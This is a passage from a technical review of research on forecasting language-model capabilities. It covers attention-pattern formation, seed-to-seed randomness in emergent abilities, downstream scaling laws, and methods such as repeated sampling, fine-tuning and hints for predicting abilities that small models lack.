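Induction heads also form early in larger models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked them in three models with about one billion active parameters. Two thirds of the induction heads in the finished models were already induction heads within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. But only about a third of the heads that were in either the early set or the final set were in both, so a capability can persist while the parts that produce it change.

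Xu also found that the same change in attention can be sudden in one model and gradual in another. Many heads come to put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. In one model, the share of heads doing this rose from 7% to 70% between two consecutive saved copies. In the other two, which differed in training data or architecture, it rose gradually.

The attention formula may matter too. In a simple copying task, *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) reports a sharp drop in loss at around 300 training examples with softmax attention, the standard kind, in which the weights add up to one. Linear attention, a simpler variant, went through a different transition without a sudden drop. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) similarly interprets sudden changes in BERT, an older language model, as transitions that occur once there is enough data, but acknowledges that experiments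 on finite networks can't strictly prove this.

### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about how these patterns relate to new abilities in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten training runs with different seeds for each size and up to 154 checkpoints (saved copies) from each run.

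They used four simple tests, each consisting of one prompt with one right next token:

- finishing a string of numbers that had already appeared in the prompt
- completing a word seen earlier from its first part
- writing the next number in a numbered list
- working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

An ability counted as present once the right token was the most probable one.

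Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, while others of the same size did. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it. Among the models that succeeded, larger ones learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds.

The researchers also tracked the probability of the right token, a continuous metric. It stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. For most of training, checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so the change may have been more gradual than it looks.

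Around the time of the jump, some attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the relevant tokens. To test whether this caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint, recorded one head's attention pattern and imposed it on the same head in the earlier checkpoint, leaving everything else unchanged. They repeated this for every head and selected the 16 that most increased the probability of the correct token. Imposing all 16 patterns at once gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's performance.

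So the earlier checkpoint could already use the relevant information, but its heads were not bringing it to the right place. But the experiment brings the ability forward by only one checkpoint and doesn't show how much earlier the method would work. The team also chose the heads after seeing the ability appear, so the method explains a jump without forecasting it.

Testing a single prompt can make a model's improvement on a whole task look more sudden than it is. The researchers found that models began to succeed on different examples of the same task at different times within a run. In the largest models, different examples of the repetition task still relied on many of the same heads, with an average overlap nearly five times what random selection would give. This may be because a model learns how to repeat a string before it learns to recognise every situation that calls for repetition.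 The score on a benchmark with many questions could then rise gradually even if the model's answer to each question changed abruptly.

### Input length and sparsity

In ordinary text, nobody knows the ideal attention pattern. Baherwani and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on two artificial tasks for which they did.

In the first task, the model receives a string of random bits and must produce another of the same length. Each output bit depends on whether the number of ones among a few particular input bits is odd or even, as in Michaud's dataset. With 16 input bits, three of which mattered for each output bit, the loss fell in steps. Each step came when the model learned which input bits determined one of the output bits.

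The researchers then added a bonus to the attention given to the correct bits, and the model learned smoothly and almost immediately. So the calculation itself was easy, and nearly all the difficulty lay in finding the correct bits.

The difficulty depended on the length of the input and the share of bits that mattered. With 8 input bits, the models could learn every version of the task. With 16, they had the most trouble when about half the bits mattered. With 32, they almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 training steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them.

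Part of the reason may be the number of possible patterns. There are 32 ways to choose one bit out of 32 and only one way to choose them all, but about 600 million ways to choose half. The count can't be the whole explanation, because there are only 496 ways to choose two bits, yet the models could reliably learn only the one-bit and 32-bit versions.

The second task was a cellular automaton, a row of coloured cells that changes step by step. One of 256 rules determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The model has to work out the rule from the earlier steps. The pattern it needs is always three neighbouring cells in the previous row, however long the row is.

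Longer rows nevertheless made the task much harder. The loss stayed flat for longer before it fell, and with 512 cells, or about 8,000 tokens of input, no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers steered attention towards the correct cells, progress began after about 100 steps regardless of length. Models of this size could therefore learn the task quickly with help directing their attention, but a tester who saw only the unaided models might conclude that they were too small.

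More attention heads lowered the final loss on both tasks. The team suspects that each head searches for useful patterns separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find the right one. This could help explain why larger Pythia models learned earlier and more reliably.

The difficulty also depends on the architecture. MLP-Mixer, a network that combines positions using fixed learned weights, was much faster than the transformer on the bit task but worse on the cellular automaton.

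In both artificial tasks, the relevant tokens are always in the same relative positions, whereas induction heads have to find them by their content, which may be easier or harder to learn. The Pythia experiments covered only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Nobody has shown that writing a working program or proving a theorem similarly depends on a few attention patterns.

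### Differences between training runs

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied the role of chance more systematically. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers to see whether they had learned a general method. The models wrote their answers backwards and had hints to help them line up the digits. At each size, the team trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed.

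At many sizes, some models nearly always failed on the longer numbers, others got many of them right, and few were in between. As size increased, more of the models got many right.

This makes the typical result jump even when the average changes smoothly. Suppose, to simplify, that every unsuccessful run scores 5% and every successful one 90%:

| Share of runs that succeed | Most common score (mode) | Average score (mean) |
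|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 14% |
| 30% | 5% | 31% |
| 45% | 5% | 43% |
| 55% | 90% | 52% |
| 70% | 90% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

The mode jumps from 5% to 90% when successful runs become the majority, but the mean does not jump at that point. No run in this example scores the mean of 52%, so a developer who trains one model is more likely to get a result near the mode than near the mean.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether the two groups were a product of all-or-nothing scoring. They scored each sum by the loss on the digit with the highest loss, and the results still formed two groups. This measure is demanding, since one bad digit determines the score, but it is continuous, so it has no cutoff that could create the groups artificially.

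Even with luck, models still seem to need a minimum size to learn counting or addition. In a similar experiment on counting, single-layer models never handled sequences longer than those they had seen in training, however wide the models were. On addition, no model with fewer than three layers succeeded. But the minimum size can be well below the size at which most runs succeed, so someone who trained one model per size would probably put the threshold too high.

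Chance can also make progress appear to reverse. In the counting experiment, the average score first fell and then rose as the models became wider. It fell only because fewer runs succeeded, while the scores of the successful runs kept improving with width.

Training larger models from scratch hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the team took two of Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then trained each model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. They repeated this with 80 different random replacements per setting, though some additional tests of the larger model used only 20.

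When practice questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they did not produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions. At 10%, the models split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 reached about 25% or more. The larger model did so consistently at 10%. For the smaller models at 10%, the loss on the MMLU answers also formed separate groups, and a statistical test showed that this was very unlikely to be a coincidence. The loss on the training text did not split, so a developer who watched only that loss would not have known which runs had learned to answer the questions.

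This is weaker evidence about MMLU than it might seem. Many of the "successful" models had learned to give an answer in the right format but were hardly better than guessing, so the split mostly reflects which models learned the format. The models also kept nearly all of their original parameters. The experiment shows that chance affects how a model relearns a skill after damage to its last layers, but not how much the results of complete pretraining runs would differ.

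The average doesn't always change smoothly either. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 80 small models per setting to turn statements into questions. The examples fitted both moving the first auxiliary verb to the front and moving the main one, which is the correct rule in English. Other sentences in the training data could hint at the correct rule. When the share of sentences with such hints reached 10%, the average score on a test that distinguished the rules jumped from near zero to about 80%. Larger models applied one rule more consistently, but some of them applied the wrong one.

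### One run at each size

Most comparisons of model sizes use one training run at each size. Suppose the probability of learning a skill is 0.1 for a small model, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.9 for a large one, and a researcher trains one of each. There is a 40.5% chance (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9) that only the large model learns the skill, and the same chance that both the medium and large models learn it but the small one doesn't.

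| Small, medium, large | Probability | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fail, fail, succeed | 40.5% | The skill emerges at the large size |
| Fail, succeed, succeed | 40.5% | The skill emerges at the medium size |
| All succeed | 4.5% | Every size has the skill |
| All fail | 4.5% | No size has the skill |
| Any other order | 10% | A larger model lacks a skill that a smaller one has |

Two researchers could follow the same procedure and confidently report different thresholds when only the probability of success changes with model size. Using the same seed number at every size wouldn't help, because a small network's random starting values have no meaningful relation to a larger network's.

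Repeating the small runs would reveal more, but would take much more compute. If each run has a 0.1 probability of success, it takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of at least one success.

It is unclear how much this matters for the largest models. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues, which found that abilities generally appear at similar stages of training across seeds, although a few runs differ substantially. Luck also mattered less for the larger Pythia models, all of which learned to repeat a string. But every model has some skills at the limit of what it can learn, even if a larger model may learn them easily. For those skills, a single run is weak evidence of how likely another run of the same size is to succeed.

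## How well do scaling laws forecast benchmark scores?

A benchmark score is an average over hundreds or thousands of questions, so luck in learning any one skill matters less. If small models already do better than guessing, forecasters can also extrapolate the trend in their scores. They can either predict the loss first and convert it into a score, or predict the score directly from compute. Tasks on which every small model fails need other methods.

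### From compute to loss to accuracy

In the two-step method, the forecaster trains a series of small models and fits two curves. The first is a power law from training compute to loss, usually the loss on the right answers to the benchmark's questions. The second converts that loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, b is the near-chance accuracy of very weak models, and a is the most that accuracy can rise above b. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy has made half of that rise, and k sets the steepness of the curve. Meta used a version of this method for Llama 3.

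The second curve can magnify an error in the first. Suppose b is 25%, a is 70 percentage points, L₀ is 1.0 and k is 8. A forecaster who expects a loss of 0.90 will predict an accuracy of 73%. If the loss turns out to be 0.95, the model will score 67%, even if the sigmoid is exactly right.

### Straight from compute to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and found that, for a fixed number of tokens per parameter, accuracy Q depends on compute C in a simple way:

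−ln(Q) = A / C^α

The constants A and α differ between benchmarks. Each tenfold increase in compute divides −ln(Q) by the same factor, so accuracy rises slowly at first, then faster, then levels off near 100%. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. For example, if guessing gets 25%, a score of 40% becomes 0.2.

A second version has separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D), like Hoffmann's law but without the constant E:

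−ln(Q) = A/N^α + B/D^β

For LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word from a long passage, the fitted constants are A = 11,417.5, α = 0.5088, B = 90.98 and β = 0.2349. With 20 training tokens per parameter, they give:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.301 | 0.346 | 52% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.093 | 0.202 | 74% |
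| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.029 | 0.117 | 86% |

The first two rows fall within the range of models the team trained. The third extrapolates to about 30 times the compute of their largest run, so it is much less certain. It also assumes that a perfect score is possible, although some benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions. When the team instead estimated the highest achievable score from the data, they got about 95% for LAMBADA. The same method gave implausibly low ceilings of 51% and 78% on two other benchmarks, where no model used for the fit had come close to a perfect score.

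To test the direct method, Krajewski's team fitted the compute formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

In the team's comparison of the two methods, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average. The two-step method was off by 4.7 points when the second step was a sigmoid and 4.4 when it was a straight line. On ARC Challenge, the two-step sigmoid fit the existing scores better than one of the direct curves did, but its forecast was worse. A close fit to existing scores is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

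The two-step method can do better than this. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) used a law based on Meta's to forecast the results of a model with eight times the compute of the largest run used to fit it. Both the model's loss on the right answers and its CORE score, an average over many tasks, matched the predicted curves. But this was a single run, and averages over many tasks tend to be easier to forecast. Krajewski and colleagues, for example, were off by only 1.2 points when they forecast the mean of ten benchmarks.

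### Tasks without a clean trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had used the formula y = a × e^(cx) + b to relate the score y to the loss x on held-out text. If the formula holds, plotting y against e^(cx) gives a straight line.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed such a line closely. On some of the others, models got worse as their loss fell, or improved at first and then got worse. Scores on other tasks were very noisy or showed no visible trend, and on some they stayed flat before rising steeply.

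The choice of held-out text used to measure loss could also change the result. Lourie's team compared models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama, on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a plausible continuation. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code.

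Two research groups could find different trends even when they used the same training data and held-out text. Lourie and colleagues highlight three discrepancies among ten tasks that two groups had both studied. CommonsenseQA scores improved steadily in one group's experiments but rose and fell in the other's, which offered fewer answer choices per question. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in one set of models because the models' losses were too similar. MMLU scores improved in both groups' experiments, but the curves differed in shape and noisiness.

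These findings are compatible with Krajewski's because the two teams asked different questions. Krajewski's team asked how far a trend continues once it has begun. They kept the training recipe and data mixture the same, chose twelve popular benchmarks, and left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing. Lourie's team asked how often a clean trend exists, and their 46 tasks included many on which models had barely started to improve or never did.

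The required shape of the curve also matters. Lourie's team counted a score that stays flat and then climbs as irregular, because it cannot follow a straight line. Krajewski's formula can describe such a curve if some of the models are already on the rising part. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. The 39% success rate comes from one collection of tasks and models, so it is weak evidence of the odds for a benchmark chosen for its steady improvement.

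### When equal loss means equal ability

Lourie's comparison of C4 and RedPajama suggests that the relation between loss and ability depends on the training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs on the Line* with more than 6,000 checkpoints. They varied the data, architecture, model size, tokenizer and training settings, and plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the right answers to benchmark questions.

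The points followed a power law with an offset on each axis:

task loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ is the lowest loss that models trained on a given dataset could reach on the text, E₂ is the lowest they could reach on the task, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. Changing the architecture or the tokens usually moved it only slightly, and model size had almost no effect.

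The clearest examples are pairs of models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. Each pair has a transformer based on Llama 3 and a model that uses Mamba, an architecture without attention heads.

| Training data | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
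| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

Two Llama models, one trained on FineWeb-Edu (a collection of educational web pages) and the other on C4, have the same average loss on general text, but their losses on the correct benchmark answers differ by 0.74. The models trained on The Pile predict general text best but do worse on the benchmark answers than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. A forecaster can therefore reuse a fitted curve for a new architecture trained on the same data, but needs a new curve when the data change.

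Du and colleagues had already found that models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss and the same training data. Mayilvahanan's team extended this to different architectures, but they measured ability by the loss on the right answer, which is a weaker measure because it doesn't reflect how probable the wrong options are. On ARC Challenge, the Mamba models' loss followed its curve closely even though their accuracy never rose above chance.

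The choice of training data can also determine whether there is any trend to forecast. Krajewski's team repeated their experiment with C4 instead of a mixture that included code and maths. Their formula still described eight benchmarks well, but the models did no better than chance on coding and maths tasks.

### Forecasts from public models

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead pooled the published results of 77 models from 21 families, such as the three sizes of Llama 2.

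Compute alone is a poor basis for comparing families, because some get much more ability out of it than others. Ruan and colleagues therefore looked for a few underlying capabilities that all the models share:

1. They used principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising correlated measurements, to reduce each model's benchmark scores to three numbers. These accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, a kind of general ability, for nearly 80%.
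2. They checked that, within a family, each number rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The slope and starting point differ between families.
3. They fitted a sigmoid from the three numbers to the score on the task of interest, using all families together.

Owen had already found in 2024 that a sigmoid was the most accurate link between a model's scale and its benchmark scores, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

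In the main test, Ruan's team fitted the method to 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and forecast the scores of the other 30. For several of the abilities that Wei's team had called emergent, these forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts based on compute. With so many models to compare, the team also found that the apparent jumps were steep but smooth curves. It published its fitted formulas in May 2024, and four months later their forecasts were still accurate for 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

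That was a real test because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that did not yet exist. The method also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for agents (models that take a series of actions to complete a task), but this is much less convincing evidence because only one or two models were held out on each benchmark.

A forecaster who uses this method needs the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. If the model does not exist yet, the forecaster has to estimate them from the past trend in its model family, which brings back the problem of extrapolating from a few models. The method is most useful for predicting the result of a resource-intensive test from tests that take fewer resources to run.

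Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask what score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good further training. They collected about 5,000 existing results and tested over 2,000 more models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a sigmoid curve to the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, this score was 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

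The researchers fitted the boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is less precise than it sounds, because if 96% of new models fall below the boundary, twice as many exceed it as intended. The share also doesn't show how far above the boundary those models scored. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the sigmoid boundary missed the intended share by 2.2 points, while a flat line that ignored compute missed it by 3.6.

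On the hard maths problems, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary at the same pretraining compute. Models that had only been pretrained were far below the boundary on these problems but already close to it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. So a compute-based forecast can go out of date quickly where training after pretraining matters most. Zhang and colleagues tested only amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, so their results show how well a boundary holds for later models of similar scale, but not for larger ones.

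### Forecasts with more information than the loss

A single average loss leaves out much of what a forecaster could know about a model. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast the rest of a training run from its beginning. The network receives the model's past benchmark scores and the probability the model assigns to each of 256,000 tokens of held-out text. They trained it on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks.

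Given the first 20% of a new training run, the network predicted later scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. Sigmoid curves that map loss to accuracy had an average error of 3.56 points, even though Hu's team gave them the true future loss. The new runs included models of up to 12 billion parameters and one with a partly different architecture. The network also gave a range for each forecast that was meant to contain the true score 80% of the time and did so 77.6% of the time.

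Some of the benchmark results are less impressive. On MMLU, the network's error was 2.0 points, but a version given only past scores did almost as well, with 2.1. The sigmoid's error was 3.6, barely better than the 3.9 from always predicting the average score in the training data. The small models in these experiments probably made little progress on MMLU, which would make their scores easy to predict with low error. The forecasts also extend only from 20% of a training run to its end, a fivefold increase in compute, and the developer must have already started training the model.

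Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measure how well a model predicts each token of an expert's solution instead of having it write its own. In their main experiment, the expert is a stronger model. From the predictions, they calculate 80 statistics, such as how often the expert's token was among the model's top five guesses, with extra weight on rare tokens or on places where the model was uncertain.

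They used these statistics to rank 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks. They fitted a combination of the statistics on four of the benchmarks, and it ranked the models on the other two with an average correlation of 0.81, where 1 means the correct order and 0 means no relation. The correlation for loss on ordinary web text was only 0.36. The models came from six families and had received different further training, which probably explains why their losses were hard to compare.

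A ranking gives less information than a score forecast, but Patel and colleagues also forecast accuracy during training. Over an 18-fold increase in compute, their method had about half the error of existing ones. In practice, both methods mainly require a supply of good solutions, and the ranking method also requires scores on some related benchmarks.

### How far ahead the forecasts reach

Most of these tests extrapolate by a factor of less than 20. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* tested larger factors. The researchers tried to forecast how well the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters and about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, would do on GSM8K, using only models trained with less compute. They repeated the forecast with different limits on how much training compute those models could have used.

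Forecasts based on compute became reliable once the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. When models had a single attempt at each problem, the remaining error was about 10% of −ln(success rate). If the true success rate were 5%, a forecast off by that much would be 3.7% or 6.7%.

The researchers also tried a formula based on the probability that each model gave to a correct written solution. Its constants stayed stable even when they fitted it only to models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target model. But its forecasts were no more accurate overall than forecasts based on compute. To use the formula before training a large model, a developer would also have to forecast the probability that the model would give to those solutions.

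Forecasts from very small models also depend on careful tuning. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted loss laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size did not produce a usable law, but trying 256 produced an accurate one. Small models are unusually sensitive to these settings, so a developer who tunes them poorly may mistake bad tuning for an effect of scale. The paper also found that small errors grow during extrapolation, even with careful tuning.

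A developer who keeps the data and training recipe fixed can reasonably expect forecast errors of about two points on benchmarks that are already improving, and larger errors on maths. The best evidence for that accuracy covers less than a tenfold increase in compute. To stay within the range that Krajewski's team tested, a developer planning a run of 10^25 FLOP would need a pilot run of about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A much cheaper pilot of 10^23 FLOP would be at the edge of what worked for Pythia on GSM8K.

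## Can a capability be forecast while small models still fail at it?

To forecast from an ordinary fit of benchmark scores, you need some models that already do better than guessing. When every small model scores near zero, there is no trend to extend, and very different curves fit equally well. For example, in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a standard S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a maths competition for strong high-school students. The curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100%, but it scored 12%.

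Each model had ten attempts at each of 60 problems, or 600 attempts in total. Suppose that the 1.5-billion-parameter model got four of them right. The forecast for the 32-billion model would then depend almost entirely on a handful of answers from the 0.5-billion model:

| Right answers from the 0.5-billion model | Forecast for the 32-billion model |
|---|---|
| 3 of 600 | 1.5% |
| 2 of 600 | 4.5% |
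| 1 of 600 | 24% |
| 0 of 600 | Close to 100% |

In the last row, the fit keeps improving as the curve gets steeper, so the forecast approaches 100%, but one lucky answer would lower it to 24%.

Researchers have tried to get a better signal from weak models by giving them far more attempts, fine-tuning them on the task, and giving them hints.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

A model that fails 600 times may still have a small chance of success. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured that chance by sampling answers to each question until one or two passed, then dividing successes by attempts. They stopped after 10,000 attempts per question on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and after 100,000 on other tasks.

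They then fitted a curve with the same form as Krajewski's, using the number of parameters N in place of compute:

success rate = e^(−c/N^α)

The team trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. In each series, they used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion.

| Task and training data | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve for each question | Actual |
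|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 6.55% | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 5.19% | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.377% | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.238% | 0.311% | 0.261% |

Fitting a separate curve to each question usually helped because the questions differed so much in difficulty. From the smallest model to the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 0.4% to 80% on one HumanEval problem and from zero to 0.8% on another. Where the small models succeeded too rarely to fit a curve, the team estimated the success rate from the loss on a reference solution.

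The almost perfect forecast in the first row must be partly luck, since the same method was off by 19% of the true value on Emoji Movie. The method also extrapolated only a short way, to a model with about 2.5 times the training compute of the largest model used in the fit.

The method needs more attempts as the success rate falls. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts needs about 100,000 attempts to produce one success. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, call this overhead prohibitive. The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where guessing succeeds too often. Lucky guesses were a problem even on Emoji Movie, where Hu's team had to remove films whose titles are common words, such as *It*.

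Some abilities also grew faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model must pick up an odd pattern from a few examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On three tasks, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, the success rate rose faster than the formula predicts.

Hu's team suspects that this acceleration happens because larger models switch to a better method. The need for several correct steps can't explain it. If each step follows the formula, the slowest-improving step eventually limits the success rate for the whole task, so that rate improves more slowly than the formula predicts.

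Suppose that −ln(success rate) starts at 8 for one method and falls by 20% with each tenfold increase in size, while for a second method it starts at 20 but falls by 60%. The first method is better at the two smallest sizes, with success rates of 0.03% and 0.17%. At a size 100 times larger still, the first method succeeds 1.7% of the time and the second 28%. A forecaster would have had no warning of this from the small models' scores. Hu and colleagues could fit such a curve to their five tasks afterwards, but they did not forecast any of them.

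### Fine-tuning on the task

Fine-tuning lets a model beat guessing at an earlier point in pretraining, and more examples move that point earlier still. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* uses this pattern to forecast when models will beat guessing without fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, measured how the point moved, and extrapolated to the few solved examples in an ordinary prompt.

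They fitted two formulas together:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

E = k × (ln D)^α + C

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the baseline score, and E is the loss at which the model starts to beat that baseline. As the loss falls below E, the score rises in a straight line with slope A. D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants.

The team used checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model from OpenLLaMA, an open family modelled on Meta's Llama. The checkpoints scored near the baseline on all four test tasks when given only a prompt. The team then used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to find the real threshold.

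| Task | Forecast threshold (loss) | Actual threshold (loss) | Furthest successful forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |

The thresholds in the table come from fits to all the available checkpoints. To find the reach in the last column, the researchers removed the later checkpoints and counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. That margin is generous, because a difference of 0.1 separates the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from the 34-billion one, which took 2.6 times as much compute to train.

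The forecasts were also fragile. Removing only the last checkpoint raised the error on CommonsenseQA from 0.003 to 0.985, and nearly all of the estimated uncertainty range was just as far from the truth. The method takes considerable compute overall, although no single run is large. For GSM8K, the team fine-tuned each of eight checkpoints on the full training set and on twelve smaller samples, for a total of 104 runs.

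They also made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems that every model they had still failed at. Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of the problems. They forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No one can test this because Llama 2 has no model of that size.

It is unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might teach the skill, or it might only bring out what the model already knew, as practice with exam questions seems to do on MMLU. The team found that training a short prefix for the prompt, without changing the model's weights, hardly moved the threshold, but even a very small update to the weights moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did.

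### Separating easy and hard questions

An average score sometimes hides a trend in the existing results. Wu and Lo found that scores on easy and hard questions can move in opposite directions before a jump in performance, and they tried to use this pattern for forecasting. They compared 56 models, scoring each by the probability it gave to the right option relative to the others.

One of the hardest MMLU questions for small models is about the direction in which heat "doesn't flow". The models favoured "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't". A slightly better model might therefore do worse on this question if it has learned more physics but still misses the negation.

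The temporary dip in scores on easy questions may have a different cause. Questions count as easy here if small models tended to favour the right option, which they could do without knowing the answer. On one of the easiest questions, about support for the Social Security Act in 1935, the average probability they gave each option fell steadily from A to D, and A was right. Some of the dip may come from models losing biases like this, though Wu and Lo compare it to a known pattern in which larger networks first overfit and then improve.

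Their forecasting method has four steps:

1. Sort the questions into three groups by how well models below the threshold do on them.
2. Fit a curve to the easiest group and another to the hardest, using only those models.
3. Extend both curves to larger models and average them.
4. Convert the average into accuracy, using the relation between the two measures in the smaller models.

This method predicted the rise better than a standard S-shaped curve did on an arithmetic task, MMLU and a set of questions in Persian. But the researchers located the threshold by eye, from a chart that included the larger models, and used it to decide which models to fit. A real forecaster wouldn't have the larger models' results, and so wouldn't know where the threshold was. The researchers also chose the type of curve after seeing the pattern. The curve for easy questions is a fifth-degree polynomial, which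 can swing sharply just beyond the data. The result is stronger evidence that averages hide trends than it is that jumps can be forecast this way.

Xu and colleagues, at ByteDance, more cautiously forecast only the questions that show a usable trend. They sample 100 answers per question from each small model and group questions whose success rates rise in a similar way. They set aside groups with no usable trend, forecast the rest, and estimate the full score from that subset. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error was 1.55 percentage points on eight benchmarks. The method requires that small models can answer some of a benchmark's questions and that results on the others follow in a regular way, so it can't help if the small models fail at everything.

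### Giving the model hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues make every question easier by an adjustable amount. They use three kinds of hint, each with a level H that is zero for the original benchmark:

- **Truncation** puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30% of it.
- **Masking** shows the whole solution with some words hidden. At H = 0.3, a random 30% of the words are visible.
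- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token of the answer.

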